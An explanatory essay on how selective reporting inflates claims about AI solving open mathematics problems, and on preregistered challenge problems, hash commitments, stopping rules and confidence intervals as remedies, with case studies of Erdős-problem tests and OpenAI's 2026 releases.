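# Preregistered challenge problems as a guard against cherry-picked AI achievements

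## How true results can give a false picture of what AI can do

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) cherry-pick when they report the favourable outcomes of a larger set of attempts without reporting the rest. One proposed guard against this is the preregistered challenge problem. A challenge problem is one that someone other than the solver sets publicly, with stated rules for what counts as a solution. To preregister a test is to publish a dated record, before the test, of what the testers will try, how they will score it and what they will report.

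Cherry-picking can mislead even when every reported result is true. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems began to solve open problems in mathematics, including a famous question about distances between points in the plane, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026. Outsiders could check the proofs but could not see how many other problems the same systems had failed on. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, complained that much of the public evidence suffers from reporting bias, because "successes are announced and failures are not". Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, make a similar point in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The denominator is the number of problems or attempts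 that produced the announced successes.

### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is that an AI system has done something at least once, and one correct proof is enough to establish it. A rate claim is about how often a system succeeds on a stated class of problems under stated conditions, so establishing it requires counting the failures as well as the correct proofs.

Suppose a company runs its system on 500 open problems and gets 10 correct proofs. A rival picks 10 problems, and its system solves all of them. If both companies publish only their proofs, the two announcements look the same, although the first system failed on 490 problems and the second on none. Those failures don't make the proofs less valid, so someone who only wants the theorems can ignore them, but they matter to a mathematician who wants help with a new problem.

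Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from the cases they draw conclusions about. Readers of the first company's announcement make this error if they take the 10 proofs as a sign that the system usually succeeds.

Where researchers have published their failures as well as their successes, the success rates vary a good deal, and the rate for one class of problems can't be assumed to hold for another. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by writing and mutating programs, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them (about a third), matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili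 and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked AI attempts at Erdős problems and found success rates of one to two percent. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt each at 68 difficult Erdős problems, all open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model then unreleased, solved two (about 3%), and the other four models solved none.

### Where selection enters

Selection starts with the choice of problems. Erdős posed many hundreds, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that they differ hugely in difficulty and in how much effort people had spent on them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". A company that runs its system on a long list and publishes the solutions it gets has therefore selected the easier problems,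 perhaps without meaning to. For the 68 problems, Bloom instead picked those that seemed to him the most interesting and hardest of the 652 still open.

A developer can also run the same system on the same problem many times and show only the run that worked, without saying how many attempts were made. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many papers on AI agents base a score on a single run, and that few papers give the number of runs.

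Developers also choose which model to show. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, note that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking platform before one release and put forward the best. The best of 27 scores tends to be high partly through luck. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), privately testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points on the rating scale of Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The gain is smaller when the variants are similar, and Yang and Chen point out that it would be almost nothing if all 27 were near copies.

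An AI model is often run through a harness, the software that splits up tasks, calls the model repeatedly and checks its work. Changing the harness can affect a score more than switching to a new model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software engineering test with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an older model.

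A badly connected harness can make a capable model look weak, so the higher figure is not always the inflated one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) mentions a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, and its own experiments show that a harness that helps one model may not help another. The problem is trying several harnesses and then publishing the best score under the model's name alone.

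Human help is harder to quantify. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a specialist in optimisation, used ChatGPT to work on a question that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs, so Ryu checked each one and fed the correct parts back in with a new prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version. The full result took a few more days. The headlines "AI proves 42-year-old conjecture" and "Expert proves conjecture with AI assistance" would both be defensible, but only the second suggests that a non-expert who typed in the question might not get a proof.

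Someone then has to decide what counts as success. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows in unusual detail how much this matters. In December 2025 a team led from Google DeepMind ran a research agent on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. An automatic checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Literature searches showed that other people had already solved eight of the remaining 13 problems, which left five apparently new solutions, some of them partial.

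From one experiment, a company could truthfully report that 31.5% of its gradable answers were correct (63 of 200), or that its agent had found something new on 0.7% of the problems (5 of 700). The team had counted nine new solutions before it finished checking the literature. Partial credit gives a company even more choice over what to report. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tests models on open problems in theoretical science. Its reviewers rated between 60.0% and 90.7% of one model's unsolved attempts as more than trivial progress, depending on who did the rating.

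Publication is the final filter, and it is much older than AI. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a comparison in psychology between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, which journals guarantee to publish whatever the outcome. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of this very large gap may reflect riskier hypotheses in the Registered Reports. *Reproducibility* (2025) lists the usual reasons negative results go unpublished: journals reject them, writing them up takes time, and few people cite them.

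Published results on AI in mathematics are filtered in the same way. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and 103 of those problems remained open. This does not mean that AI has a success rate of 86%, because mathematicians seldom write papers about problems that they and their software failed to solve.

### What repeated attempts do to the numbers

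The effect of trying again follows from a short formula. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an AI system has a 5% chance of success on each of 20 independent attempts, the chance that it fails every time is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Its developer therefore has about a 64% chance of getting at least one success to show the public.

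*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates three quantities that announcements tend to conflate. "Pass@1" is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, "pass@k" is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and "pass^k" is the chance that all k succeed. For the system above, with k = 20, pass@1 is 5%, pass@k is 64%, and pass^k is practically zero.

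Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes. The same model faces the same problem each time, so if it fails once, it will probably fail again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compare the attempts to members of one household in an opinion survey, whose answers resemble each other. They prove that if p is the average success rate over a set of problems, the formula gives an upper bound, and that the true figure falls further below it the more the problems differ in difficulty. The table shows this for three imaginary systems, each with an average success rate of 5% over 100 problems.

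| Chance of success per attempt | Problems solved with 1 attempt each | Problems solved at least once in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every problem | about 5 | about 64 |
| 50% on 10 problems, 0% on the other 90 | about 5 | 10 |
| 100% on 5 problems, 0% on the other 95 | 5 | 5 |

The Erdős tests came out much closer to the lower rows. After the official run, Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra try the problems again, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. It solved one problem in 6 of 6 attempts, another in 4 of 4, a third in 2 of 4, and two more in 1 of 3 each. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none of them. In total, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance of success, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems instead of five, and the odds against solving any given problem in six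 out of six attempts would have been several million to one. The varying budgets make the data harder to compare, but they cannot explain why the successes were concentrated on so few problems.

Correlation also limits how much a tester can learn about the average success rate by repeating attempts. Bay and Yearick use a standard correction from survey statistics, in which n attempts with correlation ρ between them give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 20 attempts count as about seven, and no number of attempts counts as more than ten. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

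Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's official score separately from the results of extra attempts. The official score is 3%, based on one attempt per problem at up to $300 each. The announcement also states that the model solved 5 of the 68 problems at least once, and that all attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

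### What a small test can show

Even without selection, a short test leaves a lot of doubt about a system's true success rate. If a system solves 7 problems out of 10, the obvious estimate is 70%, but a system with a true rate of 50% or 90% will sometimes get the same score. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

The exact 95% interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from about 35% to about 93%. The lower end is the true rate at which a score of 7 or more out of 10 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a score of 7 or less would occur only 2.5% of the time. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true rate.

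A larger test narrows the range. For a score of 70 out of 100, the exact interval is 60% to 79%, while a score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 2 out of 68 gives an interval from 0.4% to about 10%. A model that solved none of the 68 could have a true rate of up to 5%, so the gap between first and last place on that test is less certain than it looks.

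Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the more familiar formula based on the bell curve, which usually gives error bars that are too narrow for small tests. After a perfect score, even on only ten problems, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the system never errs. They consider the exact interval somewhat too wide and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that puts 7 out of 10 between 40% and 89%. With either interval, a reader learns little more than that the system succeeds fairly often. All these intervals account only for chance, so they don't correct for the bias introduced if the company picked its 10 problems because they suited the system.

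### Fixing the claim before the test

Preregistration works by fixing choices before anyone knows which will look best. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies an especially strict form of this to p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their finished protocol and a rule for which future models would qualify. They then applied the protocol to six models released later, which they could not have tuned it to because those models did not yet exist when they registered it.

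A useful record also covers what happened before registration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template in which researchers state how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tried during development, and how they will treat refused or garbled answers. Trying fifteen prompts is often legitimate, but readers need to know about it. Registering the scoring rule guards against outcome switching, which means replacing the measure of success named in advance with one chosen after the results are known.

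A test is blind if its answers are hidden from the contestants or its graders do not know whose work they are grading. First Proof, a set of research problems with unpublished solutions, is blind in both ways. Hiding the answers protects a test from contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the answers or close variants of them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and online discussions of test questions as contamination, so a search for exact copies will miss some of it.

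Leaked test problems can greatly inflate a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four publicly available models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, along with the reference solutions. It scored 100% on that test, but under 4% when it got no credit for the leaked problems. On average over 20 such tests, the same correction moved it from first of the four models to last. The corrected score is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, but the original score is no evidence that it could.

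Open problems have no published answer to leak, but a problem listed as open may still closely resemble one that has been solved. Feng and colleagues' agent solved an Erdős problem that was listed as open but turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

None of these precautions helps if the claim is too vague to be proved wrong. A capability claim is falsifiable when its author has named, before the test, a result that would count against it. Tao's template for the usual claim about AI and mathematics is that some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks with some success rate. Hardly any result could contradict this claim until each "some" is replaced with specifics. For example, a score of 2 would have refuted the claim that "GPT-6 Astra, working alone with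 $300 per problem, will solve a quarter of these 68 problems."

A short test has to allow for luck. If a system solves 70% of the problems in a certain class, it will score 4 or less on 10 problems drawn at random from that class slightly less than 5% of the time. Someone who claims the 70% rate can therefore announce beforehand that 4 or less counts as failure. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) likewise commits to a threshold in advance for tests of AI safeguards, arguing that moving it after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias. Failed attempts can't refute an existence claim in this way. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failures on 56 problems don't contradict the statement that it has solved open problems in mathematics.

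## The case for fixing the problems in advance

Tao gave *Mathematics in the Age of AI* as a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, and published it as an essay in August. Most of it is about what mathematicians should value if AI becomes good at research, but Tao also explains why people can't agree on how good AI already is. There are plenty of results, but most have "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". People who announce them often don't say how many attempts they made, how much computation and human guidance they used, or how close the problem was to earlier work.

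None of this requires dishonesty. In a social media post that January, Tao (2026) wrote that people and companies have little incentive to report that their tool got nowhere on an open problem, and that news of a failure is less likely to spread. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao recalled at the congress that mathematicians used to judge work by its results and paid little attention to how people had reached them. That was good enough, Tao said, until people found "a way to automate outcomes without process". Tao was talking about how mathematicians come to understand and value a proof, but the remark also applies to measuring ability, because an AI company's proof could have come from one attempt or a thousand.

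Adamczewski and Bloom took four shortcomings of announced results from Tao's lecture and added one of their own:

- Reporting bias: outsiders don't know how many problems the system failed on.
- Costs: they don't know how many attempts and how much computation a solution took.
- Human help: they can't see the prompts, so they can't tell how far a mathematician steered the system.
- Contamination: they often can't tell how much of the solution was already in the training data.
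- No comparison across models: different models rarely face the same problems, so nobody knows which is best or when models first became able to solve a given problem.

The case for registration that follows from these complaints has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To know how often an AI system succeeds, people need to know how many problems it tried as well as how many it solved.
2. Companies decide what to announce after they have seen the results, and they gain more from announcing successes.
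3. Announced successes therefore can't show, on their own, how often a system succeeds.
4. If testers publish the problems, the conditions and the scoring rule beforehand, and promise to report every outcome, outsiders can see when a result is missing or a rule has changed.
5. So anyone who wants others to believe a claimed success rate should register the test before running it.

Tao's essay points to First Proof as an example of a controlled test but doesn't draw this conclusion. Adamczewski and Bloom go further, and argue that a benchmark run under controlled conditions "addresses every shortcoming except the fourth", which is contamination. A test can be controlled without being registered, since a tester can fix a list of problems in private. Registering the list creates a public, dated record, which lets outsiders check that the tester didn't try several lists and publish only the best.

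Registration deals most directly with reporting bias. If a company registers 40 problems and reports on five, everyone can see that 35 are missing. Registration does less to address costs and human help. The company can commit to a spending limit and to working without mathematicians, but outsiders have to trust that it kept its word unless it publishes full logs or lets someone else run the system. Registration doesn't help compare models if the company tests only its own, because a comparison requires several systems to take the same test.

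Preregistering a problem doesn't remove its solution from a model's training data, so avoiding contamination depends on which problems are chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom reduce the risk by using open problems, but they admit that this doesn't settle how original a solution is. Contamination is a matter of degree, and a model that recombines known techniques may be doing legitimate research. The protection also weakens as people solve the problems and publish the answers. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all the models on the rest, so the usable list will shrink.

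### What a complete registration contains

The table shows what a company might register for an imaginary test of one AI system on 40 open problems.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Problem statements | The 40 statements in the attached Lean file (Lean is a language in which a computer can check proofs) |
| System version | The exact model version and all its settings |
| Harness | The attached code, including every prompt word for word |
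| Budget | $200 and 48 hours per attempt |
| Number of attempts | Two per problem; one success is enough |
| Permitted human help | None, except to restart an attempt after a machine fails |
| Grading rule | The Lean checker accepts a proof of the exact statement or of its negation |
| Stopping rule | The test ends after 80 completed attempts, whatever the score |
| Reporting | All 80 outcomes and any restarts, by a stated date |
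| Refuting result | The company predicts at least 10 solutions, so 9 or fewer refute the prediction |

The model version has to be exact because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. For the same reason, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends also recording the date of access. It calls for the full text of the prompts instead of a summary, since small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour.

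The grading rule matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how far a social media post will spread. A model that only has to predict whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because so few posts do. A model that has to predict the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

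A stopping rule prevents testers from ending a test when the score happens to be good. Suppose a system has an even chance of solving each problem. On a fixed set of 10 problems, it has about a 38% chance of solving more than half. If the tester can stop after any of the 10, the chance of being able to report a score above half of those attempted rises to about 75%.

In Adamczewski and Bloom's own test, a spending limit fixed in advance excluded a result that they could otherwise easily have justified counting. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so their harness calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued until they had cost $545 to $572. During one of these attempts, the model disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open, at a cost of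 $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left the disproof out of the official score because it had exceeded the limit, and reported it separately. They also disclosed a flaw that they couldn't correct: the model was shown the wrong balance while it worked, and might have spent differently if it had been shown the right one.

Plans can change for good reasons. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual practice as following the plan as closely as possible and reporting any divergence. Researchers can also register in stages. Hofman and colleagues propose registering the question, the data and the measure of success before anyone trains a model, then registering again before the final test. An AI company could likewise register the type of problem and the scoring early, then add the model version and harness just before the run.

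### Proving that a text existed without revealing it

If a problem setter publishes the problems in advance, a developer can tune its system to them. The setter can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the problems and keeping the problems secret until the test.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a standard one, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, or recover an unknown text from its hash except by guessing.

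The setter puts the problems and answers in a file, adds a long random string, and publishes the hash of the whole file. After the test, the setter releases the file so that anyone can compute its hash. If the two hashes match, the setter has not changed the file since publishing the first one.

The random string prevents readers from guessing a short text from its hash. If a company hashed the sentence "Our system will solve 7 of the 10 problems" without the string, a reader could hash all eleven versions, from 0 to 10, and see which one matched. A company could also backdate a hash on its own website, so it should post the hash somewhere that other people date and archive.

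The setter can also publish the answers in encrypted form and release the key later, so that everyone already holds the full text when the key comes out. Some common encryption methods let a dishonest setter prepare one file that decrypts to two different texts with two different keys. The setter can rule this out by publishing a hash of the answers as well.

Neither method prevents cherry-picking by itself. A company could publish hashes of all eleven predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Readers need to know how many hashes it published, and the company has to commit to revealing the prediction behind every one. Registries that keep plans private have the same weakness, because someone could file several plans and release only the one that worked. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), OSF let researchers keep a plan private for up to four years, and AsPredicted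 let them do so indefinitely.

### Earlier attempts in machine learning

Machine learning researchers tried preregistration well before AI systems began to solve open problems. They ran a small trial in computer vision in 2019, and *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) then set out a pilot at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Bertinetto and colleagues objected to a system that rewards researchers mainly for beating the best existing score on a standard test. Under this system, researchers leave out their negative results, and other groups waste time repeating the same failures.

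At the workshops, researchers submitted a proposal that described an experiment but contained no results. Reviewers judged the idea and the design. The researchers ran the experiment only after the proposal was accepted, then wrote up what they found, and negative results were welcome. For the 2021 edition, *Pre-registration in a nutshell* explains that a second round of review would check that the researchers had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan.

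The 2020 workshop led to 23 full papers, collected in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020). *The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues), written for the next year's edition, reported requests to repeat the event and "strong community interest", but the 2021 workshop accepted only ten proposals. *Reproducibility* (Israel and Gabryel Mason-Williams) describes both workshops as small initiatives with few submissions compared with the main conference, and reports that AI research venues did not require preregistration as of 2025.

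The idea continued mostly as a series of proposals. *Preregistering NLP Research* argued for preregistration in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, but conceded that "there is no silver bullet to cure sloppy science". Hofman and colleagues had machine learning researchers use their preregistration template on a practice problem and then interviewed them. Several might have overestimated their model's accuracy without the template. This is encouraging, but a few interviews can't show how large the benefit would be across a field.

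The workshops also relied on a promise of publication, even if the experiment failed, to get academics to register their plans. An AI company that announces results on its own website doesn't need that promise, so it would need another reason to register, such as credibility with customers or regulators.

### Whether cheap experiments make registration pointless

Michelle Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, revived the case for preregistration in a different type of research. Behavioural scientists now give AI models economic games, moral dilemmas and similar tasks, either to study the models or to use them as cheap substitutes for human participants. These experiments leave the researcher many choices.

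To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions. Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. By choosing among defensible versions, a researcher could report that AI models show human-like anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. A researcher could even make an effect look robust by reporting it in three models from different companies.

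Horton and two colleagues argued in 2023 that registration makes little sense for such experiments. With human participants, each extra version of an experiment takes time and money, which discourages researchers from trying one after another. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. If another version costs almost nothing, researchers can keep trying until one works, and readers of the final paper will never know. Vaccaro writes, "Preregistration provides the friction that cost no longer does." Vaccaro compares this with reviews of existing medical studies. Reanalysing published data is also nearly free, yet researchers widely support PROSPERO, a registry for such reviews, because reviewers have so much freedom to choose which studies and outcomes to include.

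A sceptic might object that the registration form itself doesn't make cherry-picking harder, because a researcher can spend $1,000 on 1,000 trial runs, pick the best version and only then register it. Vaccaro accepts that this can happen. The proposed template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and to confirm that they have not started collecting data. Dishonest researchers can still lie, but they would leave a dated false statement that a colleague or a leaked log could expose.

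A company can exploit this loophole especially easily if it works from a public list of open problems. It could try them all in private, register the ten it had solved, and then solve them again under perfect test conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected price of solving one of their problems at roughly $10,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. An outside setter can close the loophole by supplying new problems that the company has had no chance to try, which is why the proposal calls for challenge problems as well as registration.

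Vaccaro also considers the complaint that any single registered version is arbitrary, given the thousands of alternatives. Researchers can answer it by registering a range of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results. Registration also allows unplanned discoveries, as long as researchers label them as unplanned.

Many machine learning researchers would prefer to publish their code and let others rerun the experiment. Vaccaro supports this too, but points out that the code reproduces only the version the researchers chose to publish. The researchers already know what they tried, but a reviewer who wants to find out whether the result depends on that choice would have to pay for and run the alternatives, often under a tight deadline.

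## The case that a checked result needs no registration

In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Computer scientists had used the conjecture as an assumption in many proofs, and now they can't. They would have lost that assumption even if OpenAI's model had first failed on a thousand other conjectures.

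The simplest argument against registration is that a reader can check a proof without a record of earlier failures. Hidden failures do far more damage in statistics, where if 20 teams test a useless drug, one of them may well get a positive result by luck. But no number of attempts will produce a correct proof of a false statement. On this view, anyone who wants to know whether AI can do research mathematics should look at the theorems, and a registry would only add paperwork.

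Even Epoch AI, which builds tests to measure success rates, partly accepts this argument. Its *About FrontierMath*, written in July 2026, introduces a set of open problems for testing AI. It says that achievements such as the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that May "function as an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Epoch AI still wants a denominator, because these results don't show how common such successes are among problems that mathematicians care about.

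Mathematicians used the unit-distance result without waiting to learn how many other problems had been attempted. By 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* listed five papers that followed from it. Bloom, who has complained about successes being reported without the number of attempts, co-wrote one of these papers, which disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, for real numbers.

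### Rare successes and short lists

A new ability may first show up as an occasional success, which a short list of registered problems would probably miss. For example, in its largest release, in October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts at least three of the results as "Fields Medal level", meaning good enough to earn a mathematician the field's most famous award.

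Suppose an evaluator had registered 40 of the 4,000 problems, chosen at random, and three of the 4,000 led to results of that level. The chance of missing all three would have been about 97%. The evaluator would probably have seen three or four successes and reported a fairly accurate success rate, without learning that the model could do the work that astonished mathematicians most.

The argument is at least as strong for dangerous abilities. If a model has broken one widely used cipher, the people who rely on that cipher gain nothing from hearing that the model failed to break 500 others.

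It is also hard to register a test for some abilities, because nobody knows in advance which problems will reveal them. Epoch AI wants to find out whether AI can develop new theory instead of applying known techniques, but it expects to learn which of its problems required new theory only by studying the solutions. A registered scoring rule can cover whether the model solved a problem, but not the more interesting question of whether solving it required new theory.

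These objections apply more to short lists than to registration. A company can register 4,000 problems almost as easily as 40, and it can publish only a hash of the file if it wants to keep the list from competitors. It can also still announce a discovery that was not on the list. The case against registration therefore has to be that a record of the attempts adds nothing useful, and OpenAI's releases are a good test of that.

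### The ten results of August

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published "a selection of ten results", all from an internal version of Astra. One was the first proof that there are non-sofic groups, which are groups that finite structures can't approximate in a certain sense. The proof settled a central question in group theory. People used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each. This evidence is about as good as a reader who only wants the theorems could ask for.

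OpenAI estimated that the computation needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per problem, at the price of one of its commercial models. This estimate covers only the problems the model solved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on the day of the release that there was "no news" on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without reaching a solution, though Willison took the $2,000 to be the cost of each result.

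Three weeks later Persiflage (2026), in *OpenAI, updated*, passed on a rumour from San Francisco that OpenAI had "tried something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". Persiflage is the pen name of the number theorist Frank Calegari, who thought the figure plausible but didn't know how close the source was to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed the rumour. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated that it implied a success rate of about 2%.

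Even if the rumour is true, the model may have solved far more than 2% of the problems, because that figure counts only the ten out of 500 that OpenAI chose to announce. OpenAI called the ten a selection, and a reader of Calegari's blog had heard that the company had plenty of unreleased results. Calegari didn't know how to account for those.

The rumoured number of attempts would make a clearer difference to the cost. If each of 500 attempts cost $200, the total would be $100,000, or $10,000 for each announced result. That is fifty times the figure readers would get from OpenAI's announcement, which left out the number of attempts.

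The standard for inclusion was loose as well. In the text that Willison quoted on 1 August, the ten problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The website Human Progress reproduces a different version, in which each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". The first version is about how long mathematicians had been stuck, and the second is about how far the model got. Some of the ten results settle their question, but others, such as the new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, only improve on what was known. The loose standard doesn't make the theorems any less sound and matters only to someone who wants to count them.

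### A 45% success rate with no list attached

A far higher figure began to circulate in September. Leech and colleagues contrast the October release with "the 45% rate from their earlier announcement", and cite a social media post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer. They don't say which problems the 45% was based on, how many there were, or what counted as a success.

Without those details, the figure means little. The exact 95% interval would run from 23% to 68% if the figure came from 9 successes on 20 problems, and from 42% to 48% if it came from 450 successes on 1,000. Either interval would apply only to problems like those tested, and a reader who doesn't know what those were can't tell which problems are similar.

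The fall from 45% to October's 9% may mean that the first figure was cherry-picked, but OpenAI could also have moved on to harder problems, applied a stricter standard or spent less on each attempt. Its spending certainly varied a great deal. It had used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computation on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, whereas the October results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Success rates are comparable only if the problems and conditions are similar, and outsiders know too little about either to judge that here.

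### The 372 results of October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers at once, in 372 groups, one for each problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions that the accompanying files include "statistics about the number of attempted problems", and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives that number as about 4,000. Outsiders could now calculate roughly what share of the attempted problems had led to published papers, which was a real improvement on August.

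The success rate depends on what counts as a success. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42%.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 372 results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | about 335 | 8.4% |
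| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

Chance explains little of the spread. For 372 successes in 4,000 attempts, the exact 95% interval is 8.4% to 10.2%, so moving from "any result" to "full solution" changes the rate by much more than chance could. The last row is a minimum because a missing certificate doesn't mean that a proof is wrong, and OpenAI promised to add more certificates as it obtained them.

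A certificate guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement in the Lean file. Someone still has to read that statement and confirm that it expresses the original problem, since a model can give a valid proof of the wrong statement, as Feng and colleagues found with many Erdős problems. This check can be quick. One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition written by others. Leech and colleagues conclude that the statement leaves little room for rigging.

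The papers without certificates depend on ordinary checking, which began to find mistakes immediately. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for frontier research, and three withdrawals out of 722 papers barely change the success rate.

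Still, counting the three papers as separate results can mislead. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, a famous question about whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on the other two, which are also new and come from the same release. An error in either of those two could invalidate both its own paper and the answer to Hilbert's problem.

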